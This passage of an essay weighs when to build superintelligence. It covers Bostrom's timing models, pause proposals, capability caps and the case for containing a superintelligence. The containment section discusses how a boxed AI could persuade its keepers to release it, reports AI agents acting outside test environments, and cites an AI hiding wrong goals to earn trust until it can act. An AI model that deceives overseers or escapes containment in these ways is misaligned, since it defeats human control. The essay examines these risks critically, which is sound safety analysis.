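In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes up the person-affecting view instead and asks which launch date would be best for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics have. About 170,000 people die every day, and almost everyone now alive will die within a few decades unless medicine improves enormously. He hopes superintelligence would cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health.

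He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have roughly a 0.07 percent chance of dying each year, and anyone who kept that rate for ever would live about 1,400 years on average. If superintelligence made this possible but had a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching would increase life expectancy when

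(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97.1 percent, but the threshold depends heavily on the assumed cure for ageing. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 to 60 years, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the threshold at 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

This calculation leaves out the option of waiting, so Bostrom goes on to a model that resembles Binder's. The main difference is that the yearly danger is the chance that an individual dies of any cause, which is 2.5 percent for someone with 40 years left. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

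(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g)

In the earlier example, with the launch risk falling at 5 percent a year, this comes to about 32 percent. The risk is already below that, at 20 percent, so people who want the longest expected lives should launch at once, while people who want humanity to survive, and who accept Ord's baseline, should wait 51 years. The two groups could disagree about when to launch even if they agreed on every fact about AI.

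The next table gives some of Bostrom's results for different starting risks and rates of safety progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | At once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

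The best delay is short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. It is also short when research is very fast, because most of the benefit of waiting comes early. Long delays are best only when the starting risk is high and research moves at a moderate speed.

Some of these results change a great deal when Bostrom adds more realistic assumptions. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the basic model recommends launching at once. If people discount the future by 3 percent a year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best delay goes back to zero. If people value each extra year of life somewhat less the more years they already have, it becomes 4.4 years. The choice between launching immediately and waiting a generation can therefore depend on how much people value years in the distant future.

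Bostrom then allows the rate of safety progress to change over time. Before AGI exists, researchers have to guess what it will be like. Once they have a working system, they can study it directly and get its help, so he expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. This can favor developing AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it. In one scenario, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. If AGI is available now and the starting risk is 20 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, which lowers the risk to about 10 percent.

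If AGI would normally take another five years to arrive, and the starting risk is again 20 percent, the best policy in the model is to skip those years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and be ready to slow down just before deploying it. The advice to be swift depends on the rates he chose. In his scenario, five years of research before AGI cut the risk by about 23 percent, while the first 1.3 years afterwards cut it by almost half. His model also omits any danger added by rushing, such as a race that leaves no developer willing to pause at the end.

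Under the same schedule, the best length of pause is very different if the aim is to prevent extinction. With a starting risk of 20 percent and a baseline risk of 0.08 percent a year, the chance of survival is highest after a pause of about 44 years. For this aim, even research that lowers the risk by only 2 percent a year is worth waiting for. The longer pause would raise the chance of survival from about 89 to 93 percent, but on Bostrom's assumption about death rates, about two thirds of the people alive at its start would die before it ended.

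Bostrom does not think anyone should fix a launch date in advance. In a further model, developers test the system each time its risk has fallen by another fifth, launch early if it keeps passing, and wait if it keeps failing. The tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. They still improve the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, provided the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

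He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early, so that people lose patience before a pause would be most useful. It could push the work into secret military programmes or less careful countries, create a hardware overhang, or harden into a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its own lead for safety work, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that these leads are currently a few months at most. A government moratorium could last longer, and he thinks a worldwide ban would be the most likely to become permanent and might require oppressive enforcement. Because of these complications, he says the models alone do not support any particular policy.

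### Why this is a different argument

Bostrom mentions war, bioweapons and other dangers that superintelligence might reduce, but they contribute very little to his numbers. Adding Ord's baseline of 0.08 percent a year to a yearly death rate of 2.5 percent raises the total by about a thirtieth. Removing all these dangers would leave the dates his models give almost the same. The models are about ageing, which kills individuals but does not threaten humanity with extinction, because people have children.

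In a preface to the online version, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but left it out to keep the paper from getting even longer. His conclusions therefore support the claim that many people now alive would gain from taking a large risk soon, but not the claim that humanity needs superintelligence to avoid extinction. Anyone who makes both claims should specify which one his numbers support.

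The argument from ageing also depends on whether people could develop effective anti-ageing treatments without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that narrow AI or ordinary medical research might produce them, and that the best time to launch would then be later. If death rates fell to the level of healthy twenty-year-olds as soon as AGI became available, the best pause in one of his scenarios would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years for a starting risk of 50 percent, and from 6.3 to 18 years for one of 80 percent. He does not estimate how likely this is. Someone who expects good treatments within thirty years has much less reason to risk launching superintelligence now.

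Even people who care only about themselves would disagree about when to launch superintelligence. If the launch risk falls at 5 percent a year, Bostrom's formula implies that a person with ten years left should launch once the risk is below 66 percent, while a person with sixty years left should wait until it is below 24 percent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait.

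### The replies

Bostrom's paper dismayed the mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his views on AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström first objects that the paper leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom had done more than almost anyone to establish. Bostrom can say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström calls this a form of deniability and thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish now and what they postpone.

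Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom never mentions the consent of the people alive today. Bostrom measures what is good for them by the length and quality of their lives, but Häggström doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. One could answer that they misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström replies that this would be paternalism, and an unattractive kind when it might kill everyone. He thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence.

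Readers on the LessWrong forum made similar objections when commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end, and that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom answered that he does not regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth, and that he wanted to examine one part of a complicated ethical picture at a time. He added that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but an analysis of the risks can still inform the decision, whoever has the right to make it.

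Another reader argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a small chance of immortality. This is a strong objection to using the person-affecting view alone. Under the go/no-go model, almost any gamble is worth taking if the gain in lifespan is large enough, and if an earlier generation had taken one and lost, nobody alive today would have been born.

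The readers also disagreed about how much people care about the distant future. Some cited falling birth rates, weak climate policies, and research by Stefan Schubert and his colleagues, who found that people do not consider extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. Others replied that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste. People can also care less about future people than about present ones and still care whether humanity ends.

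Even modest concern for later generations would favor a considerably later launch. Suppose the risk from launching is 50 percent today and falls by 5 percent a year. On Bostrom's basic model, people who care only about their own lifespan should launch after about 9 years, when the risk is 32 percent, and can expect to live 774 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years, they could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16 percent.

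One reader based an objection on a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under the go/no-go model, a 97 percent chance that everybody dies is then exactly as good as a plan that is certain to kill 97 percent of people so that the rest can live for centuries. Almost everyone would consider the second plan monstrous, and anyone who cares about future generations should think the first is worse, because it probably leaves no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. He also suggested that deliberately killing people at random might be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results were the same.

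Some people also reject the impersonal case for delay. The essay *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* replies to *Astronomical Waste* that the future would not be empty if AI systems replaced humanity. On this view, the deaths of eight billion people would be a terrible disaster, but a "localized, short-term" one, since the AIs could go on to fill the future. The argument works only if the AIs' lives would have value, which is uncertain because nobody knows whether they would be conscious or would care about anything worth caring about. It also doesn't support the claim that humanity needs superintelligence to survive, since humans die out in the future it describes.

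## The proposal to build a contained superintelligence as soon as possible

If people could use a superintelligence without trusting it, they might not have to choose between launching early and launching safely. Developers would build one quickly, cut it off from the outside world, and ask it how to prevent wars, stop pandemics and defend against new weapons. They would not have to finish alignment research first, because the system could only answer questions. As well as claiming that humanity needs superintelligence, this proposal claims that humanity needs it soon and that containment would make even an unaligned system safe enough to consult.

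### Its nearest defenders

The best-known people with similar views each defend only part of the proposal. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist, defends the need for superintelligence by citing humanity's eventual extinction. In a 2023 interview with The Inside View, *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, he compares people to swarming locusts. He doubts that humanity can sustain its way of life after growing so quickly from a few hundred million farmers to billions of people, and he concludes that "per default, we are dead".

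The interviewer pointed out that this could mean asteroids and wars over millions of years, or death within a century or two. Bach answered that he expected the end of a peaceful technological civilisation with plenty of food, but not necessarily extinction. When the interviewer asked how likely half of humanity was to die in the next fifty years without AI, Bach declined to give a number. His claim is therefore mainly about a global catastrophe, and is too vague to weigh against the risk from AI.

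Bach hopes AI would help people plan. He thinks leaders have no real plans for the future because, since the Second World War, the world has changed faster than they forecast. If everybody could ask a private AI how a purchase or a business decision would affect the species, humanity might act more coherently. This would help with harm that people cause through ignorance, but less with climate change, since governments already know what burning coal does. Bach also imagines billions of people using AI every day, which is very different from a few experts consulting an isolated machine.

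Bach answered "Neither" when asked whether he feared a race to AGI or thought that faster was better. He expects the major powers to build AGI once they can, because a country without it would be at the mercy of a country that had it. He thinks a good outcome is likely, but he does not rely on containment to achieve it. He mentions that the novelist Frank Herbert expected AI to be very hard to contain.

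In two essays published in 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen argued that AI would make people richer, healthier and better educated, and that governments should let companies build it as fast as they can. He dismissed the fear that AI would kill everyone as a category error. He also wrote that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, such as those from car crashes and pandemics. He argues mostly about prosperity and individual deaths. Of his examples, only pandemics could conceivably threaten humanity as a whole.

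Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, similarly argues that markets and new technology raise living standards and that regulation gets in the way. Some members also argue that survival depends on growth, because a civilisation that stops growing will decay, while one that keeps growing can spread to other planets and survive a disaster on any one of them. This is an argument for growth in general, so it also supports cheaper rockets and better reactors. Some accelerationists would be content for machines to replace humans, which would mean human extinction. Neither the movement nor Andreessen calls for containment, and Andreessen wants developers to be free to publish open models, which nobody can contain.

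*But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, responds to the claim that delay would let people die. It recommends that dying people have their brains preserved in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and considers this a better gamble than risking a rogue superintelligence. Nobody has revived a preserved brain, so the odds are unknown. More convincingly, it adds that nobody appears to have asked the sick and dying whether they want to put their families in danger for a possible cure.

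### What containment can do

A contained superintelligence can prevent wars or cure diseases only if people act on its answers, and once they do, it is affecting the world. Containment can therefore stop the system from acting directly, but not from giving bad advice or persuading its keepers to let it out.

Starting in 2002, Yudkowsky played a series of games to try to show that persuasion was a real danger. He played a contained AI in a text conversation, and its keeper was a volunteer who was sure they could keep an AI locked up. He persuaded the first two volunteers to release him and won three of the five games. He never published the conversations, and the volunteers knew that nothing terrible would happen if they lost, so the games are weak evidence about real keepers. But a superintelligence would presumably be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

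In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their test environments. Engineers will learn from these failures and build better barriers, but a superintelligence would be better than the engineers at finding weaknesses in whatever they built.

The keepers could limit the system to choosing from n possible answers, so that each answer carries at most log₂ n bits of information. A yes or no carries one bit, and choosing the best of a thousand possible drugs carries about ten. It would be very hard to manipulate somebody with ten bits, although the system could still recommend a harmful drug.

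The most valuable answers are much longer. The genetic message in a Covid-19 vaccine has about 4,000 letters of up to two bits each, or about 8,000 bits in total. A design for a fusion reactor would be longer still. The more tightly the keepers restrict the answers, the more the system resembles a narrow AI that ranks options people have already thought of, which can be built without superintelligence.

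The researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed a way to remove an AI system's motive to manipulate the people who read its answers. Each time somebody asks a question, a random device decides whether to erase the answer before anyone reads it. The system earns a score only for erased answers, based on how well its forecast matches what then happens. It gains nothing by influencing readers, because the answers they see earn no score.

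This method works best for forecasts that people can soon check, such as the number of flu cases next month. It would not work for a plan to prevent nuclear war, because scoring the plan would require carrying it out, and nobody can carry out a plan they have erased. The method also assumes that the system pursues a high score and nothing else. Giving it that goal is an alignment problem, though perhaps an easier one than giving it human values.

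People do not need to trust a system if they can verify what it tells them. Mathematics is the best example. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 newsletter *AI #196*, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The original proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At ten seconds a line, a person working full time would need about 24 years to read it. Anthropic later used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

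A program can check that every step of a formal proof is valid, so people have to check only that the opening definitions and the final statement mean what they should, and that the program works. A contained superintelligence that produced nothing but proofs would therefore be fairly safe and very useful to mathematicians.

Few of the dangers that people want superintelligence to remove allow this kind of check. Engineers could calculate whether a plan to deflect an asteroid would work, and could test it on a harmless one. Doctors could test a vaccine, but the trials would take months. Nobody could test a plan for lasting world peace before adopting it. Diplomats who understood the plan well enough to judge it would not be relying on the system, but the proposal is attractive because a superintelligence might produce plans that humans could not think of.

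Even a successful test may prove little. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, explained in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that an AI with the wrong goals may hide them until it no longer needs to, if it is clever enough to understand its situation. Its developers would then see no failures to learn from until it was too late. A contained system with the wrong goals could likewise try to earn its operators' trust by giving excellent medical advice for years.

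Human checking would also be slow. Kokotajlo imagines AIs that think a hundred times as fast as people. One of them would do almost two years of work in a week, and its reviewers would fall further behind every day. They could make it wait, but that would make it much less useful. They could use other AIs to check its work, but they would then have to trust those AIs. Or they could approve whatever looked reasonable, but then the system would really be making the decisions.

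This last possibility resembles what people in late 2026 were calling "handover". In *AI #197* (thezvi), Mowshowitz describes a debate about what humans should do if they get an aligned superintelligence. Many people in the debate do not want to give AI control of the future, but recognise that they would be under strong pressure to do so. Mowshowitz complains that "Handover is not the plan" is not a plan. The same problem arises with the contained adviser. A president who always follows its advice, because it has always been right before and rival presidents follow their own AI advisers, has handed over power even though the AI is still contained.

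### A risk that does not end

Containment gives up part of the advantage of exchanging many state risks for one transition risk. Humanity would have to survive the launch of an aligned superintelligence only once, but a contained, unaligned one would remain dangerous for as long as it existed. If containment had a 0.1 percent chance of failing catastrophically each year, the added risk would exceed Ord's baseline of about 0.08 percent a year, and the chance of failure over a century would be about 10 percent.

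The keepers could reduce this risk by switching the system off once it had answered their most important questions. Using it briefly might be worthwhile if the answers were easy to check and permanently useful, such as vaccine designs. But new weapons and diseases would keep appearing, so the keepers would have a strong reason to switch it on again.

Successful containment would create a different danger, because the people who control the superintelligence could use it to take over. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that anyone who could control a superintelligence would be enormously powerful, though he doubts it even makes sense to speak of controlling one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate challenge from a takeover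 by AI. Strong containment might make a human takeover easier, because only the few people allowed to question the machine would know its answers.

Some of the answers would be dangerous, because the system would probably have to describe a weapon no one has thought of in order to explain how to stop it. Nielsen's objection to relying on alignment, that the knowledge itself is dangerous, therefore applies to containment as well. The people running the system could refuse to ask about weapons, but then they would lose the best remaining reason to want a superintelligence.

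A group that contains its own superintelligence also cannot ensure that others contain theirs. Its rivals will learn that superintelligence is possible and perhaps how to build one, and some may let their systems act freely to get more done. The first group could ask its own system how to stop them, but it would have little time to check the plan before carrying it out.

Containment is still worth having. It could limit the damage from an ordinary mistake, let researchers study a new system, and catch an AI that is only slightly more capable than the people containing it. But it makes more sense as one layer of protection around a system that people have good reasons to trust than as a substitute for those reasons.

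### Needing superintelligence without hurrying

A person can be very pessimistic about a future without AI and still not want to rush to build it. In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 percent. He also thought that if people never got AI, there was a better than even chance that humanity would be dead or "careening towards Venezuela" within a hundred years. He considered synthetic biology the most likely cause, followed by some combination of economic stagnation, growing tyranny and falling birth rates.

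These two numbers measure different things, because a world that resembled Venezuela would still have people in it. Even if we treat both as the chance of an existential catastrophe, we can conclude only that building AI is better than never building it. Alexander made this point himself when he wrote that he did not have to support accelerationism just because 20 is smaller than 50, since short, careful pauses might make AI much safer without adding much to the other risks.

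By his figures, even a small reduction in the risk from AI would justify a pause. A 50 percent risk over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.7 percent a year, so a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI from 20 percent to 19.4 percent or less. A five-year pause would have to lower it to about 17 percent. In the earlier model, where research reduces the launch risk by 5 percent a year, the best wait with these figures is about ten years, although it raises the chance of survival only from 80 to 82 percent.

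A pause would probably do less harm than this, because Alexander expected most of the other problems to take a few generations to become critical. Bostrom's argument for launching early, which is based on deaths from ageing, also includes a pause just before deployment. A high baseline risk is therefore not enough to justify Macías's call to gamble recklessly, which also requires believing that waiting would make AI hardly any safer or that no pause could work.

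Alexander was summarising a debate in which everyone thought AI was dangerous, but nobody would defend a simple six-month pause. Most of them thought the pause would delay nothing, because companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. The companies that cared most about safety would also be the most likely to obey, so they would fall behind. The participants had several other ideas.

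- A "surgical" pause would come just before AI became dangerous, when researchers had advanced models to study. If the leading country were two years ahead, it could pause for slightly less than two years.
- A "regulatory" pause would last until governments had set up an agency to examine new models, much as they examine new drugs.
- A total stop would last as long as possible. Alexander thought it could buy a few decades at most, because computers and training methods would improve until people could train a dangerous AI on a laptop.

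The surgical pause is the proposal most similar to building a contained superintelligence. Both involve building an advanced system and studying it before release, but the surgical pause stops before the system becomes so capable that its developers could not survive losing control of it. Its main weakness is that nobody knows exactly where that point lies.

Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, rejected pauses altogether. She doubted that countries could establish a global pause that achieved its aims. Even if they could, she thought the institutions needed to enforce it would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. If a pause were not global, she expected the least cautious researchers to move to countries without one, some laboratories to work illegally, and countries to clash over when to end it.

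Her list should worry anyone who wants a long pause. Alexander thought the fear of a world dictatorship was silly, because treaties usually fail when countries refuse to sign them or later ignore them. But he admitted that governments can stop things almost by accident, as California has done with housing. A pause that lasted for generations this way would expose humanity to the decline he feared. In the end he was willing to consider a surgical or regulatory pause, but a strong one only if other countries joined.

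David Manheim, a mathematician and policy researcher who took part in the debate, concluded that the participants disagreed mainly about what would happen and hardly at all about values. Those who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and he thought most of the pessimists would accept evidence that a particular system was safe.

### The dispute over pace in 2026

Three years later, the heads of the leading AI companies were having a similar debate. In August 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the industry to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. No formal agreement required the companies to slow down, but the White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before release, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed an industry-wide body to test them.

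In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". People who want rapid progress can agree with him. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) has the tagline "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", which adapts a military saying about finishing sooner by not rushing.

On 30 November, Amodei published a second part. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. He said no incident had caused this and that the company wanted better safeguards first. Dozens of engineers had moved from making models more capable to work such as safety and monitoring, and more than a hundred other employees were following them. Smaller experiments continued, and he promised a longer delay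 if he was not satisfied by January.

Even on Alexander's gloomy figures, the other dangers would add less than 0.1 percentage points of risk during the six-week pause, so the pause would not have to achieve much to be worthwhile. Its benefit may also be small, since rival companies can keep going. Amodei said that only a law could make everyone comply. He wants companies to assess the risks before they train a model, use it internally or sell it. He also wants independent experts working inside the companies, and a regulator with the power to ban a dangerous release.

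There is reason to be cautious about his motives, since Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public eleven days earlier, and strict rules can protect large companies from smaller competitors. But a company that has just taken investors' money also has reasons not to delay its most important product.

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. This is nearly the opposite of building the most powerful system possible and containing it. A limit would make the system's answers easier for people to understand and check, but it would also rule out some of the answers people hope to get from a superintelligence. That loss might not matter for a long time if a system only somewhat better than human experts can deal with pandemics and energy.

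Any such limit requires a way to measure capability. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If pᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came in position i, its perplexity over N positions is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one quarter would score 4, and a perfect model would score 1. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. These figures must be on a related scale, since perplexity cannot be below 1.

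Pachocki wants the leading companies to agree not to go beyond a certain score until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, notes that Pachocki made the proposal when the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a report on AI speeding up AI research had alarmed many people in the industry. He did not name a first limit, and no company is bound by one. He concedes that the score does not directly measure performance on the tasks people care about, and better reasoning methods can make a model more capable without changing the score. A company could respect the limit and still build a dangerous model, so inspectors would also need to test what models can do.

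### Whether China would overtake

Opponents of a slowdown most often argue that China would use it to catch up. In 2026, Alexander wrote an imaginary dialogue in which an opponent keeps accusing a supporter of a mutual pause of wanting the United States to pause alone, even though the supporter repeatedly says he does not. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten called the opponent a straw man. Another reader said that real discussions with Andreessen and the investor David Sacks, two of the most influential opponents of a pause, had gone almost exactly like this.

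Other readers added arguments that the imaginary opponent had not made. One pointed out that a pause in training would not stop China from building chip factories. If China later broke the agreement, the American lead might by then have shrunk from ten years to two, or to nothing. Another feared that both governments would sign and then continue in secret, leaving safety researchers to study old public models while military and intelligence agencies developed new ones. Someone replied that even this would slow development, because secret programmes have no customers and far fewer researchers.

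ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States could slow down without losing its lead, even if China did not agree to slow down too. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. They train their models on the answers American models give, copy methods that have already worked, and may sometimes steal secrets. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would lose some of the benefit of following them.

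If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer to learn from it. A limit on computing power would shrink the American lead more, but less than one might expect, because each step forward requires several times as much computing power as the last. If each step required ten times as much, a company that gave up half its computers would fall behind by only about a third of a step.

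These estimates are uncertain and depend on China remaining short of chips. They apply only to a slowdown of months or a few years, because a pause of several decades would give China time to build its own chip industry. But the estimates weaken the claim that the United States has to choose between racing and losing.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues describe a much longer delay, which they call Plan A. In their scenario, the United States and China agree on limits that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. About 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect. Kokotajlo expects the equipment needed for this to add no more than about 1 percent to the cost of each new centre. Companies would publish how they train their models. If the agreement collapsed, governments would destroy the data centres built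 since it began, so that nobody could race faster than before.

Humanity could still use powerful AI in the meantime. In the scenario, developers pause in the mid-2030s at systems that outperform the best human experts, and the economy grows so fast that governments limit growth to one doubling a year. Such systems could design vaccines and search for cheap sources of energy long before anybody built a superintelligence. They would also help with alignment, which Kokotajlo doubts human researchers could solve by themselves in a decade. But they could also be misused, so some of the dangers of new technology would arrive sooner.

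One of Alexander's readers compared a pause to stopping a car to add seat belts and airbags, when the point of a car is to get somewhere fast. Kokotajlo uses the same comparison to argue the other way. Nobody can build a safe car without spending anything on safety, he says, and making a superintelligence safe takes time, among other things. He thinks it is absurd to suppose that people could learn to align one in three months.

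Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so Plan A would delay superintelligence by roughly a decade. By Alexander's figures, the other dangers would add about 7 percentage points of risk over ten years, and by Ord's, less than one. Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn against humans under current conditions, while he puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 percent. If he is even approximately right, the delay would reduce risk far more than it added to it. But his team gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening.

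## The case against leaving present risks to a future AI

Plan A delays superintelligence until 2040. Until then, people would have to reduce the risks of war, disease and climate change without its help, or hope that nothing terrible happened first. Eric Schmidt's bet that AI will solve climate change relies on that kind of hope. Someone can believe that humanity will eventually need superintelligence and still object to waiting for it. It may arrive too late, the main obstacle may not be a lack of intelligence, hoping for it may make people careless in the meantime, and it may be more dangerous than the problems people want it to solve.

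### When it might arrive

Forecasts from 2026 differ by decades. In July, Metaculus forecast "weakly general AI" for August 2028 and a more demanding version for October 2032. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If it came this century, the median expert expected it around 2050, compared with 2047 for superforecasters. Part of the gap comes from the institute's definition of AGI, which is AI that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

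The forecast dates also change. In March 2025, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) cited Metaculus forecasts that gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within two to five years (2027 to 2030), depending on the definition. By July 2026, the expected dates were a year or two later. All these forecasts are about AGI, and superintelligence might follow within months or take decades more.

A simple calculation shows why this matters most for dangers that are due soon. Suppose a danger has a chance p of striking on a known date and would kill L people, and that work begun now would remove a share r of the risk. If q is the chance that a protective superintelligence already exists by that date, the work saves on average

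p × (1 − q) × r × L

lives. Take a 5 percent chance of 10 million deaths, and defences that halve the risk. If the danger is due in 2030 and there is a 20 percent chance of superintelligence by then, the work saves 200,000 lives on average. If it is due in 2060 and that chance is 70 percent, the work saves 75,000. People could also put off preparing for the later danger for twenty years and see whether superintelligence had arrived. A defence against the earlier one would have to be under construction almost immediately.

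The same reasoning applies to nuclear war, which is a risk every year rather than on a known date. The table uses the experts' estimate of a 0.24 percent chance per year of a nuclear catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people, and their view that six modest measures, such as a crisis communications network, would halve it. The calculation starts at the beginning of 2027 and assumes, in favor of waiting, that superintelligence ends the danger on the day it arrives.

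| Superintelligence arrives at the end of | Chance of catastrophe first | With the yearly risk halved | Lives saved on average, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 70,000 |
| 2050 | 5.6% | 2.8% | 280,000 |
| 2100 | 16.3% | 8.5% | 780,000 |

Someone who gives the first two dates a 40 percent chance each and the last a 20 percent chance should expect the measures to save about 290,000 lives. More than half of that benefit comes from the 20 percent chance that superintelligence arrives very late. Even someone certain that it will arrive in 2032 has a good reason to build the network.

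People who expect superintelligence soon can reply that it makes some present work pointless. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, accepts that some current work will soon be obsolete. If AI will do a job cheaply in a few years, people can work on something else now. This is a sensible way to choose between projects. A research programme that would take forty years to produce results is worth much less if superintelligence is six years away, while a stockpile of respirators is useful immediately. But this reasoning justifies waiting only where delay does little harm. It doesn't justify putting off work to prevent nuclear war, because a superintelligence that arrived after the war could not revive the people it had killed.

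### Whether intelligence is what is missing

Even if a superintelligence arrives in time, it may be poorly suited to reducing present risks. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* questions the idea that intelligence is a single quantity of which more is always better. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have different abilities suited to their lives, and an ability that helps one might be useless or even harmful to another. If intelligence has many dimensions, knowing that a system is "far more intelligent than humans" does not tell us whether it would be good at ending a drought or a war.

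The paper then sets out a dilemma. A system with the greatest possible ability in every dimension might solve any problem that has a solution, but nobody knows how to build one, and it might take too long to compute its answers. A more limited system is more likely, but it could lack the abilities the problem requires, because designers who don't know the solution might unintentionally leave them out. Advocates often mention scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill, but few explain how superhuman levels of these would stop climate change.

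The dilemma is less severe than it looks, because a system could be far more capable than a human expert and still fall far short of the greatest possible intelligence. It only needs to be better than people at some of the tasks that are delaying a solution. The paper also doubts that fluency in language can turn into scientific creativity, but recent results in mathematics are some evidence that it can. Language models have helped to settle several open problems, including some posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős.

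Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* takes a more optimistic approach to the same question. He borrows an idea from economics. More pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes, and more intelligence does little for a project that is short of something else. He lists five things that can run short or get in the way:

- **Time in the physical world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments cannot start until earlier ones have finished.
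- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few experimental results to choose between them.
- **Predictability.** Some systems are chaotic, so that tiny errors grow quickly. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend a forecast by only about twenty days.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments can block an invention that works, as they have often blocked nuclear power.
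- **Physical laws.** No amount of intelligence will make a signal travel faster than light.

The effect of such limits is easy to calculate in a simple case. If thinking takes up a share f of a project's time, and AI thinks k times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times as fast. When half the time goes on thinking, even instantaneous thought only doubles the speed.

Amodei answers that better thinking would also reduce the time spent on experiments. If a discovery takes ten six-month experiments in a row, a scientist who chose them well enough to need only three would finish in eighteen months instead of five years. Amodei guesses that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could make major biological discoveries at least ten times as often, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He points out that a small number of researchers make many of these discoveries,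 which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some discoveries also came much later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

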